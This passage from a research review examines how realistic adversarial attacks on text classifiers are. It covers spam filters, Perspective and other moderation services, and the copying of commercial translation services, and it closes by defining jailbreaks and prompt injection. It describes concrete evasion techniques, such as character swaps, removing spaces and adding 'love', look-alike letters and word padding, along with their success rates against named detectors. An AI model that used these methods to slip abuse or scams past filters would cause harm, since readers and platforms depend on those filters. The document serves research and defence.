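The argument against requiring natural-looking text is most convincing for toxicity detection, but the largest later benchmark for that task has that requirement. For *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 versions of existing attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, and generated about 937,000 altered texts. They kept only texts that were toxic, grammatical and natural enough for a person to have written. After they also removed duplicates, 28% remained. They do not cite Chen and colleagues.

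They want attacks to use natural text because a language model can easily detect unnatural text, so a platform could catch it with a second filter. For abuse, at least, this is a better objection to crude attacks than the claim that readers would be suspicious. But the filter would also catch many harmless posts by people who type carelessly, and a platform would have to decide how many of those it was willing to block.

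The filters for grammar and naturalness removed about 73,000 texts. In samples of 200, people judged 88.8% of the texts toxic before these filters and 88.0% after. The discarded texts were therefore about as abusive as the rest, and someone who wanted to insult people could have used most of them.

Filtering made little difference to training either. Zhu and colleagues trained one detector on ordinary data, and it missed 75% of the benchmark's toxic texts. Adding filtered texts to the training data reduced the miss rate to 14.6%, and adding the same number of unfiltered texts reduced it to 16.6%. For a second detector, the unfiltered texts worked slightly better.

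The benchmark follows the spirit of the 2022 proposal in how it tests other systems. Zhu and colleagues prepared all the texts using their own classifiers and then submitted them to other detectors, so the attack required no scores from those detectors or repeated attempts against them. OpenAI's moderation service missed 22% of the texts based on Wikipedia comments and 36% of those based on tweets. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 77% and 67%, respectively. The detectors would have missed some of these texts without any alteration, but Zhu and colleagues report that the alterations made them miss more.

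### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have carried on much as before. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark for defences, still defines an attack by a "maximum imperceptibility threshold". *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a method for detecting altered text, assumes an attacker who sees confidence scores and runs TextFooler, PWWS or BAE, and calls this a practical threat model. That is hard to defend for a moderation filter, although it may fit a commercial service that returns scores to its customers.

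*Q-FAKER* follows the proposal more closely. On the eight Advbench datasets it uses, it allows the older attacks only ten queries per text. Under this limit, none of the five attacks from the 2022 comparison succeeded on more than 0.1% of the spam emails. The new attack sends no test queries and submits only one version of each text, which it prepares using a substitute classifier. It succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in the datasets on sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% of the spam. The comparison omits ROCKET, so it can't show whether the new attack's extra sophistication was worthwhile.

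*Q-FAKER* keeps the first half of each text and has a language model write a new ending, which could lose the information the attacker wants to send. Human judges gave a sample of the altered financial emails 3.84 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but that general rating doesn't measure whether a specific detail survived, such as a sales figure that an employee wants to leak. The attack also requires its user to train a classifier and compute gradients, which takes the kind of expertise that Chen and colleagues doubted real attackers have.

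Language models have since made elaborate rewriting possible without that expertise. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked fact-checking systems that look up evidence before judging a claim. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the instructions after each failure. The attacker sees only "true" or "false" and has ten queries. Against three modern systems, the method succeeded on 20% to 40% of claims, while older attacks that alter words or characters reached at most 3.9%. The older attacks need scores, not just verdicts, so Bethany and colleagues had to prepare them on substitute models, which they acknowledge makes the comparison uneven.

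Bethany and colleagues require every rewrite to be coherent and to keep the claim's core assertion. This rule is sensible for a false claim that has to convince people, and the success rates suggest that an attacker can follow it without seeing the system's scores or making thousands of queries. Much of the conflict between quality and efficiency that worried Chen and colleagues in 2022 came from the tools of the time. The experiment also counts errors where the system rejects true claims. Bethany and colleagues justify this by imagining a propagandist who wants to suppress a true story, though such a person could rarely reword the original.

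For harmful posts, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) assumes almost the same attacker as the 2022 proposal. The attacker has an ordinary social media account, knows nothing about how the moderation system works and wants a post that people recognise as harmful but the system allows. The attack changes the text's layout, and its stated goal does not require readers to overlook the change. The assumptions are looser only in that the attacker may also use confidence scores when a platform provides them.

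## What spammers and moderation evaders do

Chen and colleagues based ROCKET partly on intuition about how people get past filters. Spam provides stronger evidence, because spammers have been responding to filters for more than twenty years and public archives hold their messages. The evidence on people who evade moderation is less complete.

### Spam as a game with costs

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers had adapted to filters up to then. The usual filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from individual words, and at first it worked well. Spammers then inserted innocent words and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. When engineers changed the filters to catch this, spammers moved on to new tricks.

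Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game between a filter and an adversary. Every change to a message costs the adversary something, and every spam message that gets through brings a fixed gain. Write x for the original message, x′ for the cheapest altered version that the filter would accept, W(x, x′) for the cost of the changes and G for the gain. The adversary alters the message only if

W(x, x′) < G

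Changing a spam email to evade a filter can make it less persuasive. A spammer, they write, will not modify emails "to the point where they no longer help sell his product". Unlike the similarity threshold in the standard attack, this limit allows drastic changes if they are profitable.

In the experiments, the gain was 20 and each altered word reduced it by 1, so the adversary could make about 20 changes per message before losing the whole gain. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages. It missed 408 after the adversary replaced words with synonyms, and all 481 after the adversary added innocent words. A filter that anticipated these changes missed 164 messages with synonyms and 93 with added words.

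In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues imagined a seller who wants to call a product cheap without using words such as "free" or "sale". Synonym substitution thus had a plausible attacker fifteen years before TextFooler. But padding the message with extra words worked better, and it left the sales pitch unchanged. The figures probably exaggerate how well both attacks work, since the adversary knew everything about the filter, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice.

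The spammer and the filter also played repeated rounds, in which the spammer could only add words, and the game never settled. Once spammers overused an innocent word, the filter began to count it as evidence of spam, so they dropped it. The filter then learned that the word was innocent again, and they went back to it. An attack on a fixed model can't reveal this cycle.

### What a disguise is worth

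A spammer's profit from one campaign is roughly

N · d · r · g − c · N

where N is the number of messages sent, d the share delivered, r the share of delivered messages that bring a paying reply, g the profit per reply and c the cost of sending one message. Suppose a spammer sends 10 million messages for $500 and earns $50 per reply. All the figures below are invented.

| Disguise | Share delivered | Replies per 100,000 delivered | Replies | Profit |
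|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10 | 20 | $500 |
| Light misspelling | 4% | 7.5 | 30 | $1,000 |
| Heavy misspelling | 10% | 1 | 10 | $0 |
| Change that nobody notices | 4% | 10 | 40 | $1,500, minus the cost of finding it |

Light misspelling puts off a quarter of the customers but still doubles the profit. Heavy misspelling gets the most messages delivered but earns nothing. The unnoticeable change earns the most, but only $500 more than light misspelling, so this spammer should pay at most $500 per campaign for it. Whether attackers make subtle changes therefore depends partly on what those changes cost, and more attackers might make them if software made them almost free.

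Fraud can bring in far more per message than advertising. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) cites estimates that Americans received 78 billion scam texts in the first half of 2023 and lost $13 billion to them. That is about 17 cents per text, compared with a hundredth of a cent per email for the undisguised campaign above. Fraudsters therefore have a stronger reason than advertisers to pay for messages that look genuine.

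### Innocent words and test messages

Lowd and Meek measured how much padding a spammer would need. Using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, they trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which uses the same kind of word weights but learns them differently. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

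| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Compares public texts with public spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests words until enough of them help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Searches for the most helpful words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The top row is optimistic because it assumes the spammer chooses the best public text for each filter, and a spammer who gets no feedback can't tell which text that is. Words from Reuters news stories gave the 112 for naive Bayes, but the other filter would have required 735 of them.

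Adding random dictionary words to messages made them look more like spam to the filter. Lowd and Meek attribute this to spammers having already used random words so often that the words had become a sign of spam. This is one of the few cases in this research where a real change in spammers' tactics shows up in a filter's weights.

A spammer can test a word list once and then reuse it, whereas TextFooler has to start its search again for every review. The complaint by Chen and colleagues that real attackers can't make hundreds of queries per text therefore applies less clearly to spam. In a campaign of 10 million emails, the search that used the most queries against naive Bayes would need only about one test for every 160 messages, and it relies only on the filter's verdict. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for a campaign of that size, but point out that even 10,000 may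 be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

The paper gives no evidence that spammers ran such searches. The attacks were simulated, and a spammer would need an account behind the filter to see the results.

Retraining was the only effective defence Lowd and Meek found. Before retraining, the attacks they tested cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After they retrained both filters on padded messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the spammer in this test kept using the same list of words. Lowd and Meek assume, and say they hope, that engineers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find a new list.

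### Hundreds of ways to spell one word

Misspelling is the best-documented trick, because anyone can see it in the archives. *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching* (Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, 2006) lists the 25 most common spellings of "Viagra", both disguised and ordinary, in a public spam collection from 2005. There were hundreds of others. Spammers had doubled letters, inserted spaces and swapped in symbols, and recipients could see these changes.

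Varying the misspellings worked against filters that learn whole words, because such a filter has to see a spelling before it can associate it with spam, and any one spelling may be rare. Sculley and colleagues' filter instead used short overlapping runs of characters. It also recorded each run with its second character removed, so that a single extra or altered letter would not prevent a match. A misspelled word still shares many of these fragments with the correct one.

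The filter came second overall in that year's TREC competition, an annual test of spam filters, though it did less well on two private collections of mail. It didn't need a list of known tricks or any information about what words meant. Visible misspelling had therefore prompted a practical defence more than ten years before large numbers of researchers began attacking film review classifiers.

### Text messages in 2026

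Salman and colleagues tested which hidden changes survive delivery by sending messages to an Android phone and an iPhone, over both ordinary SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Invisible characters and look-alike letters survived on both phones. The sending app corrupted the control characters that change the order in which text appears, so nobody could have used reordering through that app, even though it had been one of the most damaging attacks on several of the models they tested.

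They then altered 300 spam messages and recorded what share three filtering apps caught.

| App | Unaltered | Most effective visible change | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 89.6% | 47.3% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield | 78.5% | 51.4% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS | 79.3% | 54.8% | 46.3% | 40.4% |

The hidden changes worked best, but visibly changing a few keywords worked almost as well. The difference would hardly justify extra effort for most advertisers, though it might for a fraudster, whose victims could notice odd spelling. Salman and colleagues nevertheless define the attacker's goal as a change that the user cannot perceive, although half of their evidence concerns visible changes.

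Spammers could often have got through without disguising their messages. On a larger set of ordinary spam, the apps missed between 8% and 27% of messages. Two online services missed 69% and 85%, and a third caught more spam but also flagged 65% of legitimate messages. These services were built for email or general text, which may explain some of the failures. Promotions were the largest group among the spam that most of the apps missed. Scams written like routine bank messages also got past the apps, since plausible wording can hide a scam without any changes to an existing text.

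The tests cover only filters that read a message's content. Salman and colleagues used a new SIM card so the sender would have no bad reputation. A real spammer also has to get past mobile operators' checks for suspicious senders, unusual volumes and batches of similar messages.

None of the altered messages came from spammers, but another test gives an indirect clue about how often spammers use look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues trained their own BERT filter and ran it on 913 fraudulent texts from a public collection published in 2024. It caught 910, which they take as evidence that the filter can handle recent spam. The same filter caught only 41.3% of messages altered with look-alike letters. At that rate, about five such messages among the 913 would account for all three misses. Look-alike letters were therefore probably rare in these scams, unless the characters were lost when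 people submitted the texts.

Newer filters may make small alterations less useful. Salman and Basta tested large language models as spam filters and found that most still classified altered messages well. But GPT-4 missed 14% of unaltered spam when it had no examples to learn from.

### Codes that readers share

People who want to get past moderation can also agree on a different word. Users of TikTok and other platforms write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex", a practice known as algospeak. Many of them want to discuss suicide or sexual health with a wide audience, so calling them attackers would be misleading. They also have to guess what a platform suppresses, so a code word's popularity doesn't prove that a filter was blocking the ordinary word.

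In 2016, users of the message board 4chan began replacing racial and religious slurs with the names of technology companies, including Google and Skype, to protest Google's work on abuse-detection software. A platform could not simply block the names, because people use them in ordinary conversation.

Replacing slurs with company names was a word-substitution attack, but most attacks in the research literature could not have found these substitutions. Those attacks search for words of similar meaning, and a company name has nothing in common with a slur until people give it that meaning. The people posting did not need to query a model or use any software. They had to publicize the code so that readers would understand it, so the platforms' engineers could also learn what to look for.

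### Human misspellings and machine-designed ones

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) built an attack from altered spellings that people had already written. Their system, ANTHRO, searched more than 18 million texts, many of them abusive comments. It grouped words by a code for their sound and kept pairs whose spellings differed by only a few characters, which produced more than 600,000 variants.

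ANTHRO uses these variants in place of synonyms in an otherwise standard attack. Le and colleagues compared it with three attacks that alter characters by rules their designers invented. Le and colleagues searched 34 million news comments for each attack's misspellings of offensive words. They also searched Reddit for misspellings of five such words, counting a spelling only if at least 50 people had used it.

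The success rates below are averages over two models and three datasets of toxic or hateful text. The last column shows the rates after software removed accents, converted look-alike letters and corrected spelling.

| Attack | Spellings found in news comments | Spellings found on Reddit | Success rate | Success rate after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 82.4% | 80% | 74% |
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 51.6% | 81% | 66% |
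| VIPER | 0.1% | 3.2% | 54% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.3% | 0% | 51% | 2% |

ANTHRO leads in the first two columns partly because its spellings came from similar comments. The low figures for the other attacks are more informative, because they show that hardly anyone writes text like VIPER's or DeepWordBug's. Simple cleaning stops most of those attacks. Human spellings follow no fixed rule, so a spelling corrector has more trouble with them.

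Le and colleagues also asked crowd workers and professional annotators to compare ANTHRO's texts with TextBugger's. Both groups more often judged ANTHRO's to be closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a person. Some said they had seen similar spellings on Reddit or YouTube. TextBugger sometimes turned an insult into an unrelated word, such as "dumb" into "dub".

These results support the critics' view that visible changes can work and that readers understand them. They give less support to the idea that ordinary users can evade a classifier as well as an automated search can. ANTHRO tries many spellings and uses the classifier's confidence scores to choose among them, which someone posting a comment can't do. When Le and colleagues inserted human-written spellings at random into as much as half of each text, the score from Google's Perspective toxicity detector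 fell only from 0.95 to 0.82. A search that combined ANTHRO and TextBugger lowered it to 0.12.

The collection also can't show how many people were trying to evade a filter. People stretch words for emphasis, alter the names of political parties to mock them, and make typing errors. ANTHRO treats all of these as variants and counts different capitalisations separately, so the 600,000 figure reflects how varied people's spelling is.

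Later experiments suggest that people can still recognise harmful content that filters miss. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, participants recognised the harmful content in over 86% of posts with visible alterations, while thirteen moderation systems each detected fewer than 1%. The attack used only three queries. Researchers designed those posts too, so the result shows that this kind of evasion is possible but doesn't measure how many people have used it.

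### How much anyone has observed

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest case that real attackers keep things simple. The team included staff at Meta and the security company Norton, and one of the paper's case studies describes how Facebook fights spam. Facebook's classifier is one part of a larger system, and a spammer may not learn whether, when or why the system acted. Research papers usually assume a single classifier that reads a post and immediately reveals its decision. An attack that depends on a clear answer to every query would be hard to carry out against Facebook.

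A second case study looked at phishing websites that had confused a commercial detector, and found no evidence of adversarial examples. In network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade detection. Because so many people are looking for attacks, this absence is some evidence that such attacks are rare. But it is weaker evidence than a similar absence of visible tricks would be, because a subtle attack that succeeds may leave nothing to examine.

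The difficulty of optimising adversarial examples may not be what deters attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common pattern, rather than the optimisation. Spammers solved a simple version of that problem by hand when they came up with hundreds of spellings for one drug. Berlin also asks why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already get past its defences.

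Four features keep turning up in the evidence on text filters, but they are not equally well documented.

| Feature | Evidence from real messages | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Visible changes | Misspelled drug names, company names used as slurs | How many subtle changes escaped notice |
| Few queries per message | Shared codes, which need none | Whether spammers test their messages on filters |
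| Shared tricks | The same misspellings from at least 50 Reddit users | How often the purpose was evasion |
| Repeated play | Random padding that had become a sign of spam by 2005 | How quickly each side adapts today |

The distorted advertisements that Yuan and colleagues collected from Chinese platforms also fit the first row, although they were images. Theirs is the only study here that set out to find and count evasive content on live platforms. Most of the other researchers took messages from archives of what somebody had caught or chosen to report, then altered them on their own.

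Platforms have much better data because they can see which posts they blocked and what the same account tried next, but they publish very little of it. Researchers who contact companies directly may learn nothing more. Salman and colleagues reported their findings to the makers of the apps and services six months before publication and received no reply.

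## Studies before 2022 that attacked deployed services

Outsiders can send text to any company's public service, even though they can't see which posts a platform blocks. Several groups attacked such services this way between 2017 and 2020, and their studies are the best counterexamples to the claim that adversarial NLP lacked a compelling threat model.

A study can attack a system that people use but that nobody has a reason to fool. For example, a company may sell its sentiment classifier to thousands of customers, but nobody gains when it misclassifies a film review.

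### Disguised insults on Perspective

Perspective is a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how likely a comment is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. It launched in February 2017 with a demonstration page where anyone could type a phrase and see its score.

That same month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine toxic phrases from the page and disguised the offensive words by doubling or swapping letters, putting a dot inside a word or spacing its letters out. The original phrases had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%, and the disguised ones between 2% and 20%. "They are liberal idiots who are uneducated" fell from 90% to 15% when they wrote "i.diots" and "un.educated". A spelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others,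 so an attacker could build a list once and reuse it, as spammers can with innocent words.

This attack has a plausible attacker, someone who wants to post abuse under a news article. The New York Times was planning to run all its comments through Perspective, which would flag abusive ones for human moderators. The moderators might miss an abusive comment that received a low score.

The access is realistic too, although the attack relies on scores. Chen and colleagues later objected that real attackers see only whether a post went through. But a commenter could test a comment on Perspective's public page before posting it to the newspaper, and Jigsaw also let publishers show people their score as they typed. The score would be an imperfect guide to whether the comment would go through, because each publisher decides which scores to act on.

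The experiment was small. Hosseini and colleagues chose the nine sets of changes by hand and did not count their attempts. They also noticed that Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings of toxic words, so an attacker might need several tries.

The 2017 paper also tested the same phrases with "not" added. "If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots" still received a toxicity score of 81%, and none of the nine phrases fell below 65%. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, call this a negation attack and report that Perspective remained vulnerable to it. The 2017 paper's term, "false alarm", is more accurate, because someone who writes that people are not idiots wants the comment published and gains nothing from a high score. The defect matters to innocent commenters, but it involves no attacker.

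Hosseini and colleagues do not mention reporting their findings to Google. A press article cited by Alexiou and Mertoguno reports an indirect response from Google, which advised in its code repository against using the software for automated moderation because "the models make too many errors".

### Removing the spaces and adding "love"

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, attacked one live service, Perspective, and seven research models for detecting hate speech, all from earlier papers. Their attacker wants a detector to accept hate speech as ordinary speech, controls the whole text and cannot see the model's weights. Because the attacker mainly wants to get the message across, "even if this required some effort on other end", they dropped the requirement that changes be hard to notice. Chen and colleagues dropped it four years later for much the same reason.

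The most effective attack in "All You Need is 'Love': Evading Hate-speech Detection" removes every space from the text and adds the word "love". A word-based detector then receives one long unknown string and one word that it associates with harmless text.

The study measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines the share of hate speech that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. All five word-based detectors fell to 0.01 or lower. The other two, which read short runs of characters, fell less, from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

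Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the attack on the nine phrases from the 2017 study. Perspective had scored each phrase at 88% or more, and the attack lowered every score to 37% or less. Perspective's guidance described phrases scoring below 40% as unlikely to be considered toxic.

Anyone could carry out this attack by hand, without sending any test queries. The main gap in the evidence is that Gröndahl and colleagues did not ask people to read the results. A short insult without spaces is easy enough to read, but a long paragraph might not be.

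They trace the weakness to the way classifiers weigh all the words in a text. A text that contains hateful material is still hate speech when something pleasant is added. They compare their attack to padding spam with innocent words, a parallel they say hate speech research had neglected.

Gröndahl and colleagues kept their attack code private, offering it only to genuine researchers. They do not report contacting Google.

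### How Perspective changed

Perspective had already improved by the time of the "love" attack. Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted the disguised phrases from 2017 and found that all nine now scored higher. The table shows four of the phrases.

| Original phrase | Disguised, 2017 | Same disguise, 2018 | No spaces, plus "love" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you think differently you're an idiot (end of a longer comment) | 20% | 94% | 35% |
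| It's stupid and wrong | 17% | 82% | 35% |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron | 13% | 64% | 35% |
| They're stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts | 2% | 38% | 37% |

*All You Need is "Leet"* (Kahu and Ahuja, 2025) also reports that Perspective "now returns a high toxicity score" for the 2017 texts. Although the paper is dated 2025, "now" probably means 2019, because the paper describes a class project and cites web pages accessed in spring 2019.

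In the same project, Kahu and Ahuja found other disguises that still worked. They replaced spaces with underscores and some letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. This moved about 80% of a set of tweets out of the top third of Perspective's scale, and Perspective returned no score for another 7%. Some tweets may have moved only to the middle third, which they label "maybe-toxic", so this was a looser test than the 40% cut-off.

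Google's most explicit response to disguised words came later. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) lists misspellings, emojis and obfuscation among the weaknesses of models with a fixed vocabulary. Such a model may split "idiiot" into unfamiliar pieces. The replacement model reads text as bytes, the numeric codes behind the characters, and learns how to group them, so a disguised word shares most of its input with the ordinary spelling. Gröndahl and colleagues had recommended character-based models in 2018, though Google was not necessarily following their advice.

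To test the new model, Lees and colleagues replaced randomly chosen characters in English comments with stand-ins, such as "4" or "@" for "a". They raised the share of replaced characters in steps from zero to half. The models performed about equally well on the unaltered text, but once characters were replaced, the new model beat the older Perspective and the other models at every level. All of them got worse as more characters were replaced. Lees and colleagues point out that these comments are not a realistic sample of how people evade moderation.

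The new model can't have caused the improvement that Gröndahl and colleagues saw in 2018, because Google launched it in December 2021. It initially covered only ten additional languages, while English stayed on the existing model. After the update, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins still found "troubling shortcomings" using a new set of test phrases (*Critical Perspectives*, 2023).

*Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) credits Perspective's progress to the criticism it received. This is plausible for the misspellings, since the scores of the published examples rose sharply, but outsiders can't trace the cause. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public list of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232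 went the other way, so a score is hard to interpret without the date of the test.

Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. If so, a commenter could have evaded Perspective by writing two polite paragraphs before the insult. None of the attacks on Perspective described here used this method.

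Outside researchers will soon be unable to repeat any of these tests. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

### TextBugger and commercial text services

In *TextBugger* (2018), which was presented in 2019 at NDSS, a leading security conference, Li, Ji and colleagues attacked far more services. They targeted ten sentiment classifiers and five toxicity classifiers, but not all were live services. One sentiment classifier was a model that Facebook had released for download, and the researchers trained two of the toxicity classifiers themselves using tools from IBM and Facebook.

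Against these targets, TextBugger needs only confidence scores. It searches much as TextFooler does, except that it first finds the sentences that contribute most to the classifier's decision. For each important word in those sentences, it tries five "bugs": inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, and replacing the word with one of similar meaning.

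| Service | Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Sentiment of long film reviews | 100% |
| Microsoft | Sentiment of long film reviews | 100% |
| IBM Watson | Sentiment of long film reviews | 97.1% |
| Google Cloud | Sentiment of long film reviews | 70.1% |
| ParallelDots | Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | 82.1% |
| Aylien | Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | 68.4% |
| Perspective | Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | 60.1% |

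The altered texts mostly kept their meaning. Crowd workers gave the original label to 94.9% of a sample of them, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts. This is much better than the results for most synonym attacks in later human studies, probably because readers can easily work out what a misspelled word is meant to be.

For toxicity, the attacker is the same abusive commenter as before. An attack on Perspective took an average of 103 seconds per comment, which is manageable for a program but tedious by hand. Li, Ji and colleagues also used their own models to prepare comments, then submitted them to Perspective without using its scores to refine them. Between 23% and 38% got through, depending on the model, so an attacker could succeed without seeing any scores. A spelling checker reduced the success rate of the ordinary attack on Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%.

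The highest success rates came from attacks on sentiment analysis, where attackers have the weakest motive. Li, Ji and colleagues point out that recommendation systems use sentiment to rank films and products, and warn that an attacker could make a very negative review look positive to the software. But someone who wrote that review to hurt a product would then be helping it. As with other attacks on sentiment classifiers, the most plausible attacker is a customer whose complaint the site would otherwise bury.

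An outsider would also have to know which service a shop uses and query it directly, because people who write reviews may never see the scores that Amazon or Microsoft return to paying customers.

TextBugger is the only one of these four studies to report a reply from the companies. According to a footnote, Li, Ji and colleagues told the companies about the findings, and the companies promised to fix the problems in the next version. The footnote does not identify who replied. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services in 2020 and found that typing errors still changed some answers, but they used different texts and random errors, so their results don't show whether the companies kept the promise.

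### Copying a translation service

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked translation services from Google, Bing and Systran in two stages. They first submitted about 4.5 million English sentences to the services and trained copies on the German translations that came back. Although the services returned no probabilities, each copy came within 0.6 points of the original on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. Wallace and colleagues estimate that an attacker could obtain the training data for as little as $10.

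One plausible attacker is a company that copies a service to avoid fees or launch a competitor. As a precedent, Wallace and colleagues cite a 2011 report that Bing had copied Google's search results through browser toolbars. But the study used ordinary sentences for copying, so this part of it doesn't involve adversarial examples.

In the second stage, the researchers used gradients from the copies to find inputs that made the copies fail, then tried those inputs on the real services. One attack altered the input sentence so that a chosen German word in the translation changed to its opposite. It worked on the copies for 77% to 87.5% of sentences, and 12% to 23% of those successes also worked on the real service. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 19% for Google, 18% for Systran and 10% for Bing.

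When "100°F" was changed to "102°F" in the sentence "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!", Google translated the temperature as 22°C, which is mild. Another attack added a string of odd words to a text. In 76 of 100 tests, Bing's translation left out both the string and everything after it.

It is less clear who would gain from attacking a translation system. Mistranslation can do harm. Wallace and colleagues mention a man whom police arrested after Facebook translated his "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them", but nobody had caused that error deliberately. Putting a trick sentence into Google Translate oneself deceives nobody else, so an attacker has to write something that another person will translate, such as a post whose last line is missing from the translation a German-speaking moderator reads. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might want to embarrass the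 company by making its system produce something vulgar.

They also deliberately made their attacks "somewhat ludicrous" to avoid exposing failures that could hurt people. Some unrealistic examples in this research may therefore reflect caution, although few papers give that as a reason.

The researchers proposed that a service defend itself by choosing slightly different translations that are still accurate but mislead anyone training a copy. In a simulation, this defence reduced the share of one kind of attack that also worked on the original service from 38% to 27%, but it made the translations somewhat worse. The researchers reported the weaknesses to all three companies and sent them the defence, but do not mention any reply.

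### Which attacks had an attacker?

The four studies contain six main attacks, and their threat models differ even within a single paper.

| Attack | Live target | Plausible attacker and gain | Realistic access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised insults (Hosseini and colleagues) | Yes | Yes: an abusive commenter avoids a flag | Yes: a public page showed scores |
| Adding "love" (Gröndahl and colleagues) | Only Perspective | Yes: the same | Yes: it needs no queries |
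| TextBugger on toxicity | Three of five | Yes: the same | Yes, if the public can query the service |
| TextBugger on sentiment | Nine of ten | Weak: a customer keeps a complaint visible | Doubtful: reviewers rarely see scores |
| Copying a translator (Wallace and colleagues) | Yes | Yes: a rival saves money | Yes: it needs only translations |
| Altered text for a translator (the same study) | Yes | Weak: someone embarrasses the company | Yes: the attacker works on a copy |

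The criticism is therefore too broad if it covers all adversarial NLP before 2022. Research on moderation had a reasonable threat model by 2017, and its target was important. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. Boucher and colleagues' 2021 attack on Microsoft and Google services, which used invisible characters, is another counterexample. None of these studies caught a real attacker using its method, but people were already evading moderation, as 4chan users did with code words in 2016.

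The choice of task mattered more to the threat model than the publication venue. A toxicity detector has obvious attackers, even if the researcher says little about them, but few papers explained why anyone would attack a film review classifier. TextBugger appeared at a security conference, but two-thirds of its targets were sentiment classifiers, which it tested on film reviews. Wallace and colleagues wanted to make security a more prominent concern in NLP and took more care over access than most researchers.

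The criticism is much stronger for the tasks that researchers most often copied from earlier papers. The papers Chen and colleagues listed suggest that benchmark attacks were also more common than attacks on moderation, but a hand-picked list can't establish this.

Citation counts don't support the claim either, and they would be hard to interpret. TextBugger belongs to both lines of research, so a paper may cite it for its work on Perspective, for its work on film reviews or only for its algorithm. Hartmann and colleagues counted 83 papers that evaluated Perspective as a detector, but that total includes ordinary tests of accuracy, so it doesn't show how many researchers tried to evade Perspective.

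## Better methods or deployed chat products: why attacks on language models became central

In 2017, Perspective gave researchers a deployed system to attack, with obvious real-world attackers, but film reviews remained a standard test for text attacks for years. Attention moved to chat models only after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two kinds of attack then became central. A jailbreak gets a chat model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection puts instructions into text that a model is only supposed to process, such as an email, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions.

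How we should judge the older research depends on what caused this shift. If it was better attack methods, the people who attacked film review classifiers were building the tools, and their lack of a plausible attacker was a temporary weakness. The critics were right about what the research lacked if chat products caused the shift.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | What changed | What would count against it |
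|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Researchers found search techniques strong enough to attack language models | Attacks spread before the techniques existed |
| Chat products | Attackers had a system to attack and something to gain from it | Popular products attracted no lasting research |
| Safety training | Developers taught models to refuse, which created a rule to break | Similar attacks appeared on models without this training |
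| Capability | Models became good enough for their output to matter | Attacks drew attention while the output was still of little use |
| Open weights | Researchers could download models that resembled the commercial ones | Attacks took off while the weights were still secret |

Several of these explanations can be true together, and some cause others. For example, a company trains a model to refuse requests largely because it is about to offer the model to the public. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (Mozes, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar chain. Capable models create threats, such as convincing phishing emails, and developers respond with prevention measures, including safety training. Jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit the gaps in those measures and bring the threats back.

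### From HotFlip to the optimisers of 2023

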